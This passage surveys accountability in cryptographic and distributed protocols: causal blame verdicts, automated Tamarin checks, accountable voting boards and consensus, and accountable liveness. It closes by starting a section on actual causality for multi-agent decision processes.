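The argument doesn't carry over to questions about how deviants influence one another. In *Universally Composable Security With Local Adversaries*, Canetti and Vald (2012) observe that a single adversary is enough for studying secrecy and correct outputs, but not for studying properties that restrict what separate adversaries can tell each other, including some forms of anonymity and deniability. Blame raises a similar problem because one deviant's program may do harm only if another deviant prompts it, and a single adversary has no other deviant to prompt.

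### A protocol with holes

To let each deviant choose its own program, Künnemann and colleagues describe a protocol in two parts. A skeleton says which parties run side by side and which secrets they start with, and it leaves one hole for each party. A function *n* then fills each hole with that party's norm. For two parties with signing keys and a trusted monitor *T*, a skeleton could be

$$\nu sk_A;\ \nu sk_B;\ \{pk(sk_A)/pk_A,\ pk(sk_B)/pk_B\} \mid \cdot_A \mid \cdot_B \mid \cdot_T$$

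Here ν creates a secret key, the braces define the matching public keys, and each dot is a hole for a program. These programs have no loops, but they can create secrets, send and receive messages, record events and branch on whether two terms are equal.

A deviation δ fills some of the holes with different programs. A deviant's program can use only the secrets available to its norm, so *A* can't start with *B*'s signing key, although *B* can send it to *A*. Trusted parties never deviate.

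The verdict keeps the three conditions of the a posteriori verdict but applies them to the programs that the deviants actually ran. For a trace *t* that violates the property φ, it contains every minimal set *S* of deviants for which

$$\exists\, t' \in \mathrm{traces}(\Pi_{\delta|S}): \quad t =_S t' \;\wedge\; t' \models \neg\varphi$$

In $\Pi_{\delta|S}$, the parties in *S* keep their deviant programs and every other party returns to its norm. The condition $t =_S t'$ requires the parties in *S* to repeat their recorded steps and exchanges, though the contents of their messages may differ, much as in the January 2015 definition.

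Suppose the monitor carries out a forbidden action because *B* gave its signing key to *A*, which used it to forge *B*'s approval. The verdict is {{*A*, *B*}}, since the forgery needed both of them. But if *B* gave its key to an outsider and *A* got the monitor to carry out the action using its own signature, the verdict is {{*A*}}, since *B*'s recklessness made no difference to the outcome.

This test also changes the verdict on the notary attack. Künnemann and colleagues don't work through the full attack, so the following calculation is new. It treats the adversary as a party with an empty norm.

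| Setting | Original attack | Cluttered attack |
|---|---|---|
| Single adversary, weakest relation | Any two notaries | Any two notaries; the server alone |
| Separate programs, all known | The adversary and any two notaries | The adversary and any two notaries |

If the adversary returned to its norm, nobody would intercept the user's request, because the notaries' programs contain no such step. The adversary therefore belongs to every cause. The server is excluded from the causes in the cluttered case because its actual program admits nobody without a correct password, regardless of what a corrupted server could have done. The resulting causes are the same sets that remained after Datta and colleagues' filter for blame.

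However, the calculation requires every party's program, and a judge normally sees only part of the trace, such as events that a trusted party recorded. A protocol provides full accountability if a fixed rule can derive exactly the right verdict from what the judge sees, for every deviation and every trace.

### The message the judge never sees

Künnemann and colleagues show that this is too much to ask, using two parties. In a concrete version of their example, a server called East holds a customer's file, which its norm forbids it to publish. The norm of another server, West, is to send East nothing. The judge can see East's public page but not the messages between the servers. One morning the file is on the page, and two explanations fit:

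| | East's program | West's program | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| East acted alone | Publish the file | Its norm | {{East}} |
| West prompted East | Wait for the word "go" and then publish; otherwise follow the norm | Send "go" to East | {{East, West}} |

When West prompts East, neither server alone is a cause. The file would stay private if either server returned to its norm, because West would not send the word or East would not act on it.

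The judge sees the same page in both cases and so must give the same verdict, but no verdict is right in both. Naming only East wrongly clears West if West gave the word, while naming both as joint causes accuses an honest West if East acted alone.

The argument applies whenever there are two untrusted parties, one of which can break the property alone, and they can communicate without the judge observing them. Adding signatures or logs can't prevent private communication, because deviating parties can always communicate outside the protocol. Künnemann and colleagues conclude that no nontrivial protocol can provide full accountability unless all messages are public.

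The definition counts a mere prompt as a cause. Künnemann and colleagues defend this, arguing that if East could prove which program it had run, it would be reasonable to hold West accountable too. The problem arises because East has every reason to claim that West provoked it, whether or not this is true.

If messages were public, the judge would have a definite answer, but not always a good one. Suppose West sent East a harmless greeting, and East ignored it and published the file. The counterfactual trace must repeat East's exchange with West, but an honest West sends nothing, so East can't be a cause alone. Taken literally, the definition makes West a joint cause. In the January 2015 definition, closure kept harmless partners among the suspects for much the same reason.

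A judge can also be unable to tell who deviated because the protocol collects too little evidence. In another example, a sender gives a receiver a value and both report it to a trusted party, but their reports differ. Either the sender reported a different value from the one it sent, or the receiver misreported what it got, and the judge cannot tell which from the record. A designer could help by requiring the sender to sign the value. A more lenient definition of accountability should still classify this protocol as unaccountable, but it should disregard the possibility that West secretly prompted East.

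### Choosing among explanations

Künnemann and colleagues therefore let the judge look for the simplest explanation. A deviation explains a trace if it could have produced the same visible record. Under the relaxed definition, the verdict must be correct for every *optimal* explanation of that record, and different notions of "optimal" give different kinds of accountability.

A notion of optimality is called sane if every deviation has an optimal counterpart that explains the same visible records without adding deviants, and every optimal deviation explains something that some deviation could have produced. These requirements guarantee weak fairness, which means that every party in the verdict did deviate, though its deviation may not have caused the violation. An honest party can't belong to a minimal set, because returning it to its norm changes nothing and an optimal explanation can't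 turn it into a deviant. The judge also blames at least one party whenever a violation occurs.

In *verdict-optimal accountability*, the judge prefers explanations with the smallest verdicts. To compare verdicts, the judge reads each one as a logical formula, so that {{*A*, *B*}, {*C*}} becomes "*A* and *B*, or *C*". A verdict $V_1$ is at least as small as $V_2$ if

$$\bigvee_{S \in V_2} \bigwedge_{p \in S} p \;\Longrightarrow\; \bigvee_{S \in V_1} \bigwedge_{p \in S} p$$

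"East and West" implies "East", so the judge blames East alone.

Künnemann and colleagues prove that, when $V_2$ isn't empty, this order means that every group in $V_2$ contains a group in $V_1$. If several parties jointly caused the violation, the judge therefore blames at least one of them, a guarantee they call weak completeness. West may escape blame at first, but East has an incentive to produce evidence against West rather than take all the blame.

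They argue that this kind of accountability can fail when the groups in a verdict overlap. Their example is a two-out-of-three vote like the notaries'. All three notaries publicly vouch for a false key, so the expected verdict consists of the three pairs. But suppose the third notary privately contacts the other two and lies only if both of them do. If either of the others told the truth, the third would too, so the verdict now contains only the pair of the first and second notaries. The public record is the same as when all three lie independently.

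The example doesn't seem to fit the order as printed, because it works only if the order doesn't prefer the verdict with three pairs. "The first and second notaries" implies "at least two of the three", so that verdict counts as the smaller one, and a judge looking for the smallest verdict would choose it. Künnemann and colleagues recommend verdict-optimality for tasks whose verdicts have no overlapping groups, such as access control, generating random numbers or holding a single third party to account.

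### Sharing secrets before the run

Under the second notion, *knowledge-optimal accountability*, deviants may share keys and other secrets before the run but may not send each other messages during it. Among the remaining explanations, the judge prefers those with fewer deviants and less shared information. East and West can't exchange the word "go" during the run, which leaves the explanation in which East acted alone.

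The restriction doesn't make deviants less capable of attacking others. Messages carry no proof of who sent them, so a deviant with another's secrets can act in its place. Künnemann and colleagues use this to show that any trace has a counterpart that is identical except that the deviants send each other no messages.

Sharing a key can make a party a joint cause, and the verdict must still reflect this. When the analyst returns a deviant to its norm, the analyst also replaces any secret that only this deviant could have shared with a useless value in the other parties' programs. In the forged approval case, returning *B* to its norm leaves *A* with a false key, so the forgery fails and *A* and *B* remain a joint cause.

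For the notaries, this notion gives the three pairs as the verdict, as expected. All three notaries visibly lied, and the third can't make its lie depend on a private message from the others.

An honest party can still pass information between deviants, though. Suppose the user announces the running count of votes to all the notaries. The first two vouch for the false key regardless, but the third waits and does so only if the count reaches two. The third lie then depends on the first two, even though no deviant has sent another a message. The verdict again includes only the first two notaries, and the judge can't distinguish this run from one in which the third would have lied whatever the count.

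In their work on automated verification, Künnemann and colleagues conjectured that attacks in which deviating parties exchange only secret information are equivalent to attacks by a single adversary. The example of the vote with a running count shows why this equivalence needs a stronger restriction.

### Programs without conditionals

A *simple deviation* adds that restriction. Deviating parties may share secrets before the run but may not communicate during it, and their programs have no conditionals. The third notary can receive the count but can't branch on it, so the judge assumes that the notary would have lied anyway, and the verdict is again the three pairs.

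Künnemann and colleagues suggest why a judge might accept this assumption. The judge could start with a program that does nothing and add only the sends and receives needed to account for the record. Since the record contains no trace of branches that a program didn't take, the procedure never adds a conditional. They compare it to the defaults that courts use when evidence is missing, such as presumptions about how consumers behave. A different judge might choose a different default, as with normality rankings for structural equations.

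Neither simple nor knowledge-optimal accountability is guaranteed to be weakly complete. Suppose a sender should give the same value to a receiver and a trusted party, and the receiver should forward its copy to the trusted party, which records only whether the copies match. In the actual run, the sender gives the receiver a wrong value. The receiver forwards it, but its program would have replaced a correct value with a wrong one. Either deviation would have caused a mismatch by itself, so the full verdict is {{sender}, {receiver}}. A simple explanation in which only the receiver sent a wrong value gives {{receiver}}, which does not blame the sender.

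The example is limited because the sender alone could also have caused the mismatch. No rule can therefore give the right verdict for every simple explanation of this record, so the protocol doesn't provide simple accountability. The example shows how an explanation can omit a culprit, but not how this could happen in an accountable protocol.

Künnemann and colleagues summarise the conditions and guarantees as follows:

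| Kind of accountability | Where it can apply | Every blamed party deviated | At least one member of every guilty group is blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All communication is visible | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict-optimal | Groups in a verdict never overlap | Yes | Yes |
| Knowledge-optimal | Groups never overlap, or deviants can't signal through others | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Simple | Widely, with automated checking | Yes | Not guaranteed |

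Full accountability is a stronger guarantee than the last two columns indicate, because it requires the judge to name all the parties that caused the violation and no others.

### What a single adversary leaves out

The main positive result of the 2021 paper connects simple deviations to the setting that existing tools use. Write Π for the protocol and *v* for the rule that produces the verdict. Then

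$$\Pi, v \vdash_{\text{single adversary}} \varphi \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Pi, v \vdash_{\text{simple deviations}} \varphi$$

In words, the rule provides accountability for φ against a single adversary exactly when it does so against simple deviations.

The proof translates traces with deviants into traces with an adversary, and vice versa. A deviant without conditionals follows a fixed list of steps, which an adversary with the deviant's secrets can perform instead. Conversely, any finite attack by the adversary is a list of messages sent and received, so it can be written as a program without conditionals. Künnemann and colleagues then argue that matching traces have the same verdict if one ignores communication between deviants.

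An automated proof of accountability therefore shows only that the judge reaches the right verdict if the deviants shared any secrets they needed in advance and then followed fixed scripts. It doesn't show that the judge would find a party whose only contribution was to prompt another. In the case of the published file, a rule that always blames East can be correct against a single adversary even if West prompted East.

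Künnemann and colleagues recommend simple accountability for deterrence, at least until tools can check protocols in which parties deviate independently. The attacks in their examples don't need the signals, and excluding East from later runs would be justified whether or not West prompted East to deviate. A court may need to know more, since civil damages can depend on how many parties were at fault.

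Attacks from outside the protocol are also a problem in the decentralised setting. Any party can receive any message in this calculus, so any deviant can do whatever an outsider without secrets can do. If an outsider could break the property alone, the judge couldn't tell which deviant was responsible. Künnemann and colleagues conclude that a protocol open to such an attack can't provide accountability under any of their notions unless the outsider is the only untrusted party.

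Later work has mostly kept the assumption of a single adversary. *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants (Full Version)* (Morio and Künnemann, 2020) extends automated checking to protocols with any number of parties. Morio and Künnemann assume one adversary and acknowledge that hidden channels make it impossible to detect every party that deviates. Graf and colleagues provide a framework that lets designers analyse a protocol in separate parts, but they leave causality to future work. They call a verdict fair if it blames only corrupted parties, which is close to weak fairness.

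In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) apply the causal definition to the public logs that help expose false website certificates. They aim to identify all the responsible parties and no innocent ones, but their analysis again places every corrupted party under an adversary's control. Under the 2021 equivalence, a certificate authority would not count as responsible if its only act was to privately urge another to issue a false certificate.

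## Protocols checked or designed to name the guilty party, 2019 to 2026

Accountability is hard to prove directly because a protocol usually has infinitely many traces, and the correct verdict on each depends on further, counterfactual traces. Protocol-checking tools mostly prove simpler statements, such as that something holds on every trace or that a trace of a certain kind exists. In their work on automated verification, Künnemann and colleagues broke accountability down into such statements.

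Under the weakest counterfactual relation, which rules out only traces that corrupt additional parties, whether a group could have produced a violation alone depends only on the protocol. A tool can therefore check this once for each group instead of once for each trace.

### Seven conditions for two doctors

Take the hospital monitor again, with two doctors who can send it signed requests. The rule that produces the verdict divides all traces into cases:

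| Case | Who signed the exceptional requests in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | Only the first doctor | {{*D*₁}} |
| ω₂ | Only the second doctor | {{*D*₂}} |
| ω₃ | Both, in separate requests | {{*D*₁}, {*D*₂}} |
| ω₄ | Nobody | ∅ |

Let $V_i$ be the verdict in case $\omega_i$, and let φ be the security property. The tool then has to prove seven conditions.

| Condition | Formal statement | For the two doctors |
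|---|---|---|
| Exhaustiveness | $\forall t:\ \omega_1(t) \vee \cdots \vee \omega_n(t)$ | Every trace falls into one of the four cases |
| Exclusiveness | $\forall t,\ i \neq j:\ \neg(\omega_i(t) \wedge \omega_j(t))$ | No trace falls into two cases |
| Sufficiency | $\forall S \in V_i\ \exists t:\ \neg\varphi(t) \wedge \mathrm{corrupted}(t) = S$ | Either doctor can get an exceptional request through alone |
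| Verifiability | $\forall t:\ \omega_i(t) \Rightarrow (V_i = \varnothing \Leftrightarrow \varphi(t))$ | The verdict is empty exactly when no violation occurred |
| Minimality | $\forall S \in V_i\ \forall S' \subsetneq S\ \nexists t:\ \neg\varphi(t) \wedge \mathrm{corrupted}(t) = S'$ | With two honest doctors, no exceptional request gets through |
| Uniqueness | $\forall t:\ \omega_i(t) \Rightarrow \bigcup_{S \in V_i} S \subseteq \mathrm{corrupted}(t)$ | The verdict never names an honest doctor |
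| Completeness | $\forall S \subseteq \bigcup_{S' \in V_i} S'\ \forall j:\ V_j = \{S\} \Rightarrow S \in V_i$ | The verdict in ω₃ includes the verdicts in ω₁ and ω₂ |

All seven hold here. If requests carried no signatures, uniqueness would fail, because anyone could send a request in a doctor's name. If the rule listed the two doctors as a joint cause in ω₃, minimality would fail, because either could have acted alone. Completeness matters most when groups overlap. Suppose all three notaries lie, and the rule lists only the pair of the first and second and the pair of the first and third. If the rule lists the second and third as a pair in another case, completeness requires it to add that pair to this one.

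Künnemann and colleagues state that a rule meets these conditions exactly when it provides accountability under the weakest relation. As printed, however, the conditions miss a mismatch in this example. If the adversary corrupts both doctors but only the first signs an exceptional request, the rule names the first, while the weakest relation wrongly adds the second, as it did with the idle third doctor. The conditions still hold because completeness covers only parties already in the verdict. The check therefore doesn't quite prove what the definition requires. Künnemann and colleagues work through the conditions with a single doctor, where the problem can't arise.

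They also say their result contradicts Datta and colleagues, who wrote that accountability depends on actual causation and is not a trace property. The disagreement seems partly about terminology. Sufficiency requires that certain traces exist, and nobody can establish that by examining each trace separately. Accountability therefore reduces to several statements about traces, but not to one set of acceptable traces.

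Handling collusion requires a stricter relation, such as the one that requires trusted parties to follow the same path through their code. The tool cannot directly compare the pairs of traces this involves, so Künnemann and colleagues make the protocol run twice in succession and treat both runs as one trace, a technique called self-composition. In the hospital example where a doctor and the chief of medicine can collude, the tool proved the 17 resulting properties in three seconds. Their first design for this example contained a mistake, and the tool found two attacks on it within five seconds.

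### Revoked certificates, public logs and tax returns

Künnemann and colleagues ran their case studies on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory. The three that concern published protocols gave these results:

| Protocol | Result | Properties | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCSP stapling, trusted responder | Verified | 7 | 945 |
| OCSP stapling, untrusted responder | Attack | 7 | 12 |
| Certificate Transparency, earlier model | Verified | 31 | 41 |
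| Certificate Transparency, extended model | Verified | 21 | 50 |
| Accountable Algorithms, first repair | Verified | 27 | 5,792 |
| Accountable Algorithms, second repair | Verified | 27 | 2,047 |

OCSP stapling concerns certificates, which link a website's name to its public key. If the matching secret key leaks, the owner should revoke the certificate. A responder signs dated statements about whether certificates are still good, and the website passes a recent statement to each visitor. The security property is that if a visitor accepts a statement, the secret key had not leaked before the statement's date. To prove this, Künnemann and colleagues had to assume that a server that leaks its key also revokes its certificate. When the responder was untrusted, the tool found the obvious attack, in which the responder reports a revoked certificate as good.

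In Certificate Transparency, public logs store the certificates that authorities issue, and auditors check the logs for tampering. The tool proved that the verdict correctly blames an authority for a certificate that nobody had properly registered, and a log operator for showing auditors inconsistent entries. The earlier model forced a dishonest operator to show an entry to one auditor and hide it from another, whereas the extended model lets the operator choose whom to deceive. Both models assume access to the authority's registration records, because a log shows which certificates exist but not whether they are genuine.

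The third protocol comes from Joshua Kroll's thesis *Accountable Algorithms* (2015). An authority, such as a tax office, applies a function *f* to a person's data *x* and a secret policy *y* that must be the same for everyone. With the first repair, the protocol works as follows.

1. The authority publishes a commitment to *y*, which hides the policy but prevents the authority from changing it later.
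2. The person sends *x* to the authority with a signed commitment to it.
3. The authority computes *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*) and returns the signed result.
4. The authority adds the person's commitment to a public log, with a zero-knowledge proof. This proof shows that *z* follows from the committed values without revealing them.
5. The person can publish a signed claim, which anyone can check against the log.

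Kroll analyzed the protocol informally and considered only whether it could expose a dishonest authority. A later analysis found that anyone could falsely accuse an honest one. One repair adds signatures and a commitment to *x* made by the person, so neither side can misrepresent what the person sent. The other has the person choose the commitment inside the zero-knowledge proof. This repair is closer to Kroll's design but requires a different proof.

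The verdict can also be that the authority and the person are a joint cause. If the authority publishes an invalid log entry, an honest person stops and makes no claim, so a false result with an invalid log entry can be published as a claim only if both deviated from the protocol.

A damaged log doesn't prove that the result *z* is wrong, and if *z* is correct, no violation occurred and the verdict must be empty. For such cases, Künnemann and colleagues give the judge an oracle that reports whether *z* is correct, and they ask whether a better design could do without it. They also note that the authority can stall the process without breaking the security property.

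### Tests with blanks for the guilty

The 2019 method lists every verdict by name. With two doctors there are four cases, and each additional doctor doubles the number. The method can't handle a protocol that anyone may join. In 2021, Morio and Künnemann replaced the list with case tests.

A case test describes one way for a violation to come about, with blanks for the parties to blame. For the hospital, "doctor *d* signed an exceptional request that the monitor carried out" covers any number of doctors. Each way of filling in the blanks that makes the test true adds a group to the verdict:

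$$\mathrm{verdict}(t) = \bigcup_{\tau} \{\, \mathrm{blanks}(\tau)\rho \;:\; t \models \tau\rho \,\}$$

Here τ is a test with blanks, and ρ fills the blanks with parties. Another test, with blanks for a doctor and a chief, would cover the requests that need approval.

The tests also determine which counterfactual traces count. Let Λ(*t*) be the set of matches in *t*, each consisting of a test and the parties that fill its blanks. Two violating traces can then be related as follows:

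$$r_\Lambda(t,t') \iff \varnothing \neq \Lambda(t') \subseteq \Lambda(t) \;\wedge\; \mathrm{corrupted}(t') \subseteq \mathrm{corrupted}(t)$$

This precisely defines the relation based on the kind of violation, which the 2019 work had left informal. It also excludes from the verdict a corrupted doctor who signed nothing, because a trace in which that doctor signs a request has a match that the actual trace lacks.

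Case tests should also give a better verdict on the cluttered notary attack, although Morio and Künnemann do not discuss it. If the user is trusted, one test blames two notaries when they vouched for a false key and a stranger got in with the password sent under that key. A second test blames the server when a stranger got in any other way. Only the first test matches the attack, so the verdict consists of the three pairs of notaries and leaves out the server, which the weakest relation had included.

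Sufficiency is the hardest condition to check, because it requires that *for every* trace with a match there *exists* another trace with only that match. Morio and Künnemann look for one such trace for each test, and then argue that any other parties could have taken the same roles. The parties can always be swapped in this way if renaming them never turns a possible trace into an impossible one.

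The protocol checker Tamarin now generates the conditions automatically. For *n* case tests, it produces 6*n* + 1 lemmas, which it then tries to prove. According to the manual, if a violation occurs without any match, the tests have missed a way of causing it, and if a match names an honest party, the verdict is unfair. Either failure rules out accountability, but accountability may still hold if the sufficiency lemma fails. Tamarin also checks for some features that could prevent replacement, and if it finds any, it warns the user to check replacement by hand.

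Morio and Künnemann used the method on mixnets, chains of servers that decrypt and shuffle messages so nobody can tell who sent which. In one kind of mixnet, senders can trace their messages through the chain and prove that a server failed to pass one on. The tool verified accountability for chains of up to five servers if senders blame only the first server where the message went missing. If they blame every server where it is missing, the tool finds an attack on any chain of two or more servers. After one server tampers with a message, the honest servers after it can't produce the expected output, so they are blamed too.

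The new method uses seven lemmas however long the chain is, while the number under the 2019 method rises from 7 for one server to 544 for five. The new method still took about 37 hours to complete the proof for five servers, but the 2019 method ran out of memory. In a study of the voting protocol MixVote, the new method verified accountability for any number of voting authorities in six seconds. The 2019 method took about 45 minutes for three authorities and ran out of memory at four.

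While deriving the new conditions, Morio and Künnemann also found that the 2019 completeness condition for collusion was incompatible with the definition of the verdict, and replaced that condition with a weaker one.

Treitz and Künnemann use Tamarin's built-in support in their 2026 analysis of Certificate Transparency, so their main remaining task was to find suitable tests and the exact security property. Some of their tests apply only after someone outside the protocol discovers that a certificate is incorrect. They also leave punishment outside the protocol.

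### An election on a dishonest bulletin board

Many electronic voting systems publish encrypted ballots on a bulletin board, and their security proofs often assume that every reader sees the same board. A dishonest board can show different readers different things. *Verifiable E-Voting with a Trustless Bulletin Board* (Rausch, Huber and Küsters, 2025) describes an attack with five voters, *A* to *E*. The first three want candidate X and the other two want Y. The board gives *A* an electoral roll that lists only *A*, *D* and *E*, gives *B* one with *B*, *D* and *E*, and gives everyone else one with *C*, *D* and *E*. If the vote counters collude with the board, all voters can confirm that their own ballot counted and that the arithmetic was right, and they all agree that Y won 2–1, although X should have won 3–2.

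The remedy is a board that is accountable for consistency even if it is entirely dishonest. This means that either all honest readers see initial portions of the same growing list, or a public procedure identifies at least one party that misbehaved. Anyone who checks the election runs this procedure first and rejects the result if the procedure identifies anyone. FabricBB, a board by Graf and colleagues, already provides this guarantee without any trusted servers.

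Rausch and colleagues built a simple voting system called ABBOVE on such a board. Its remaining weakness is that the board can drop ballots, which may look the same as network trouble. Voters therefore have to check that their ballot appears, and complain if it doesn't. If each voter checks with probability *p*, the chance that the public accepts a result with more than *k* changes to honest votes is at most

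$$(1-p)^{k+1}$$

apart from a negligible chance that the cryptography fails. If one voter in ten checks, the chance of missing more than 50 changes is below half a percent.

A complaint about a missing ballot stops the election but doesn't show who dropped the ballot, or whether the voter ever cast one. ABBOVE therefore identifies who is responsible for contradictory boards but not for missing ballots. It also needs a trusted authority to set up the election and a separate, reliable channel for complaints.

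### Four parties and quorums of three

With an accountable board, contradictory signed statements are enough evidence to assign blame without a definition of cause. Consensus protocols, which let many machines agree on a shared record, rely on the same kind of evidence.

Take four parties, *A* to *D*. In each round, their norm is to sign the first value they receive and no other, and a value becomes final with three signatures. Suppose two conflicting values both become final in the same round. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the groups that signed them, then

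$$|Q_1 \cap Q_2| \ge 3 + 3 - 4 = 2$$

At least two parties must have signed both values, and anyone who holds the signatures can prove it. More generally, with 3*f* + 1 parties and quorums of 2*f* + 1, a conflict exposes at least *f* + 1 double signers.

A cause here is a smallest group whose deviations suffice for a conflict when everyone else is honest. Whether the double signers are also a cause depends on how many there are. If *B* and *C* sign both values while *A* and *D* honestly sign one each, the evidence implicates *B* and *C*, and they are also the only cause, because a single double signer can't produce a conflict.

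Suppose *D* also signs both values. Under the weakest relation, any two of *B*, *C* and *D* are a cause, as with the three lying notaries. If *D*'s signature on one of the values never becomes public, the evidence may expose only *B* and *C*. If both of *D*'s signatures become public, the evidence exposes all three but doesn't show that two would have been enough.

Evidence of double signing can also leave out a party essential to the attack. In many protocols a leader proposes the value. Suppose *A* leads, proposes one value to *B* and *C* and the other to *D*, and then signs only one of them as a voter. *B* and *C* sign both. With an honest leader, *D* would have signed the same value as *A*, and the other value would have had only two signatures. So if we keep the programs the deviants actually ran, the cause is *A*, *B* and *C* together, but the votes expose only *B* and *C*. *A*'s conflicting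 proposals would expose *A* too, if *A* had to sign them and somebody kept both.

### Making the evidence cheaper

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes equivocation from evasion. A party equivocates when it makes conflicting statements, and evades when it sends a message that its norm would not allow given what it had received. Two signed messages can prove equivocation, but proving evasion requires knowing what the party had received.

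Their transformation, τ<sub>scr</sub>, prevents evasion from causing violations, so any remaining violation must come from equivocation. It sends every message through a broadcast procedure, and honest parties act on a message only after establishing a correct history that could have led to it. If honest parties produce conflicting outputs, every honest party obtains proof against at least ⌈*n*/3⌉ of the *n* parties. The transformation can increase communication by a factor of up to O(*n*²).

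Agreement protocols can identify culprits with less overhead by adding a round in which the parties confirm their decision. Conflicting decisions are then possible only if the culprits contradict themselves in that round, whatever the original protocol. The earlier version, ABC, required all parties to message one another. In *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond*, Civit, Collins and colleagues reduce this communication by using a randomly chosen committee to sign the confirmation and a relay procedure to spread the committee's certificates.

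| Method | Suitable protocols | Communication cost | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ<sub>scr</sub> | Any that turn inputs into outputs without timing guarantees | Multiplied by up to the order of *n*² | At least *n*/3 |
| ABC | Agreement and reliable broadcast | At least the order of *n*² added | *n*/3 |
| ABC++, the committee version | Agreement and reliable broadcast | Less than the order of *n*² added | λ/3, where λ is the expected committee size |

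ABC++ adds one round before a decision and two more to expose culprits after a conflict. The number of extra rounds for detection grows with the logarithm of *n* if each party sends as few messages as possible. Combining and checking the committee's signatures takes under 50 milliseconds.

Besides proving fewer culprits, ABC++ assumes a weaker attacker, who can't take over a party while a message to that party is in transit. It also requires a fixed fraction of the parties to stay honest. Proving fewer culprits may be enough for deterrence, since each party knows only that it might be among them, but a court that wanted to identify everyone responsible would get only some of the names.

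### Blaming parties for silence

All these methods depend on messages that a party should not have sent. If a protocol stops making progress, the fault is more likely to be a missing message, and a slow network can look the same as a silent party. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues (2025) determine when one can still prove who is guilty. They replace "the transaction is eventually confirmed", which can never be shown false from a finite log, with a deadline for confirmation.

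They also limit how unreliable the network may be. In any sufficiently long period, it may fail to deliver messages on time for at most a fraction *x* of the time. For protocols that also meet the usual standards for consensus, accountable liveness is possible if and only if

$$x < \tfrac12 \quad\text{and}\quad f < \tfrac n2$$

where *f* of the *n* parties deviate. By contrast, it is possible to design protocols that prove culprits for conflicting records even if all but two parties deviate. Symmetry gives an intuition for the limit of one half. If two equal groups each accuse the other of silence, the record may give no reason to believe one of them.

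Their protocol divides time into periods. In each period without progress, parties blame those they think caused the delay. If the network worked, honest parties never blame one another. If the network worked and an honest party led at some point in the period, all honest parties blame the same *n*/3 or more deviants. Since most parties are honest, a majority can blame an honest party only when the network failed.

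If every period had an honest leader at some point and the network worked in more than half of the periods, the judge can find at least one deviant as follows.

1. For each period, list the parties that a majority blamed.
2. Connect two periods if their lists share at least *n*/6 parties.
3. Keep the periods with at least *n*/3 parties on their list and connections to at least half of the periods.
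4. Name any party that appears on the lists for more than half of the periods kept.

Step 3 keeps every period in which the network worked. The list from such a period contains at least *n*/3 deviants, and there are fewer than *n*/2 deviants in total, so any two of these lists share at least *n*/6 deviants. The network therefore worked in most of the periods kept, which means no honest party can appear on more than half of the lists.

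Step 4 always names at least one deviant. The list from each period with a working network contains at least *n*/3 deviants. The list from any other period contains at least *n*/6, because that period shares that many with one in which the network worked. The lists average more than *n*/4 deviants each, and there are fewer than *n*/2 deviants in total, so at least one deviant appears on more than half of the lists.

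The full protocol names many more. If at most *m* parties deviate, where *m* is between *n*/3 and *n*/2, it can identify a number arbitrarily close to

$$m - \left\lfloor \frac{(1+x)(m - n/3)}{1-x} \right\rfloor$$

With 300 parties and up to 120 deviants, this comes to 90 if the network fails a fifth of the time and 80 if it fails a third of the time. The figure for one third matches the limit that Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove for a family of classical consensus protocols.

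They present these results as a foundation for practices such as Ethereum's "inactivity leak", which gradually reduces the deposits of absent parties when the blockchain stops finalising transactions. The leak does not require proof that a party chose to be absent, so an honest party whose network fails for a long time can lose money.

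## Counterfactual attribution in the logs of learning agents, 2022 to 2026

In a distributed protocol, an analyst can identify a party that stayed silent or signed conflicting messages because the protocol prescribes what each party should have sent. Programs that learn their behaviour often have no such rules. A language model may have only a few sentences of instructions for a task, and many next steps could be reasonable. It also behaves partly at random, so it may act differently if an analyst reruns it from the same point. Since each step responds to the ones before it, one change can alter everything that follows in the log.

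### Actual causes when agents follow policies

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, studied actual causes in these processes, usually called Dec-POMDPs. They are a standard model of several agents acting in a shared environment that they may see only in part. At each time step, every agent receives an observation, updates its information state (everything it uses to decide) and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and all the agents' actions. Agent *i*'s policy, $\pi_i(a \mid \iota)$, gives the probability that it chooses action *a* in information state ι. The model contains no norms, so an analyst may replace an action with any other that was available.

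Probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion. Suppose an agent lies half the time, whatever it observes, and has just lied. If it had observed something else, one set of equations could make it lie again and another could make it tell the truth, and both would fit the probabilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore write the process as structural equations with explicit noise, *U*:

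$$S_t = g_S(S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, U_{S_t}), \qquad A_{i,t} = g_A(I_{i,t}, U_{A_{i,t}})$$

Observations and information states have similar equations. The analyst keeps the noise from the recorded run, changes an action and calculates the rest of the run. The experiments use equations under which a result can change only to one that has become relatively more likely. The agent in the example would therefore lie again.

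The objection to the existing definitions rests on two poisoning examples. In the first, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and uses the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and so does nothing at the second. Changing the first action alone doesn't save the victim, because the assassin would then use the second chance. The but-for test therefore returns both actions as a joint cause, including the decision not to add poison. Halpern's 2015 definition gives a better answer, because the first action is a cause by itself if the analyst holds the second fixed.

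In the second story, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine. Had the antidote gone into the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Yet the 2015 definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause, because the victim survives if the analyst freezes the poison in the wine and moves the antidote there. Freezing the assassin's choice makes little sense, since the assassin chose the wine only because the antidote was in the water. Normality rankings don't help, because if a world in which poison and antidote meet is less normal than the actual one, the assassin's action has no witness either, and the death has no cause.

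The new definition starts with a but-for cause and divides its actions into an actual cause, *A*, and a contingency, *W*:

1. The actions in *A* and *W* together are a but-for cause, with nothing superfluous.
2. For every action in *A*, the agent's information state is the same in the counterfactual run as in the actual one.
3. For every action in *W*, the agent's information state is different.

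An action is therefore part of the cause only if the agent would still have faced the same choice. In the first story, the first poisoning is the cause and the second action is the contingency. In the second story, the assassin's action is the only cause.

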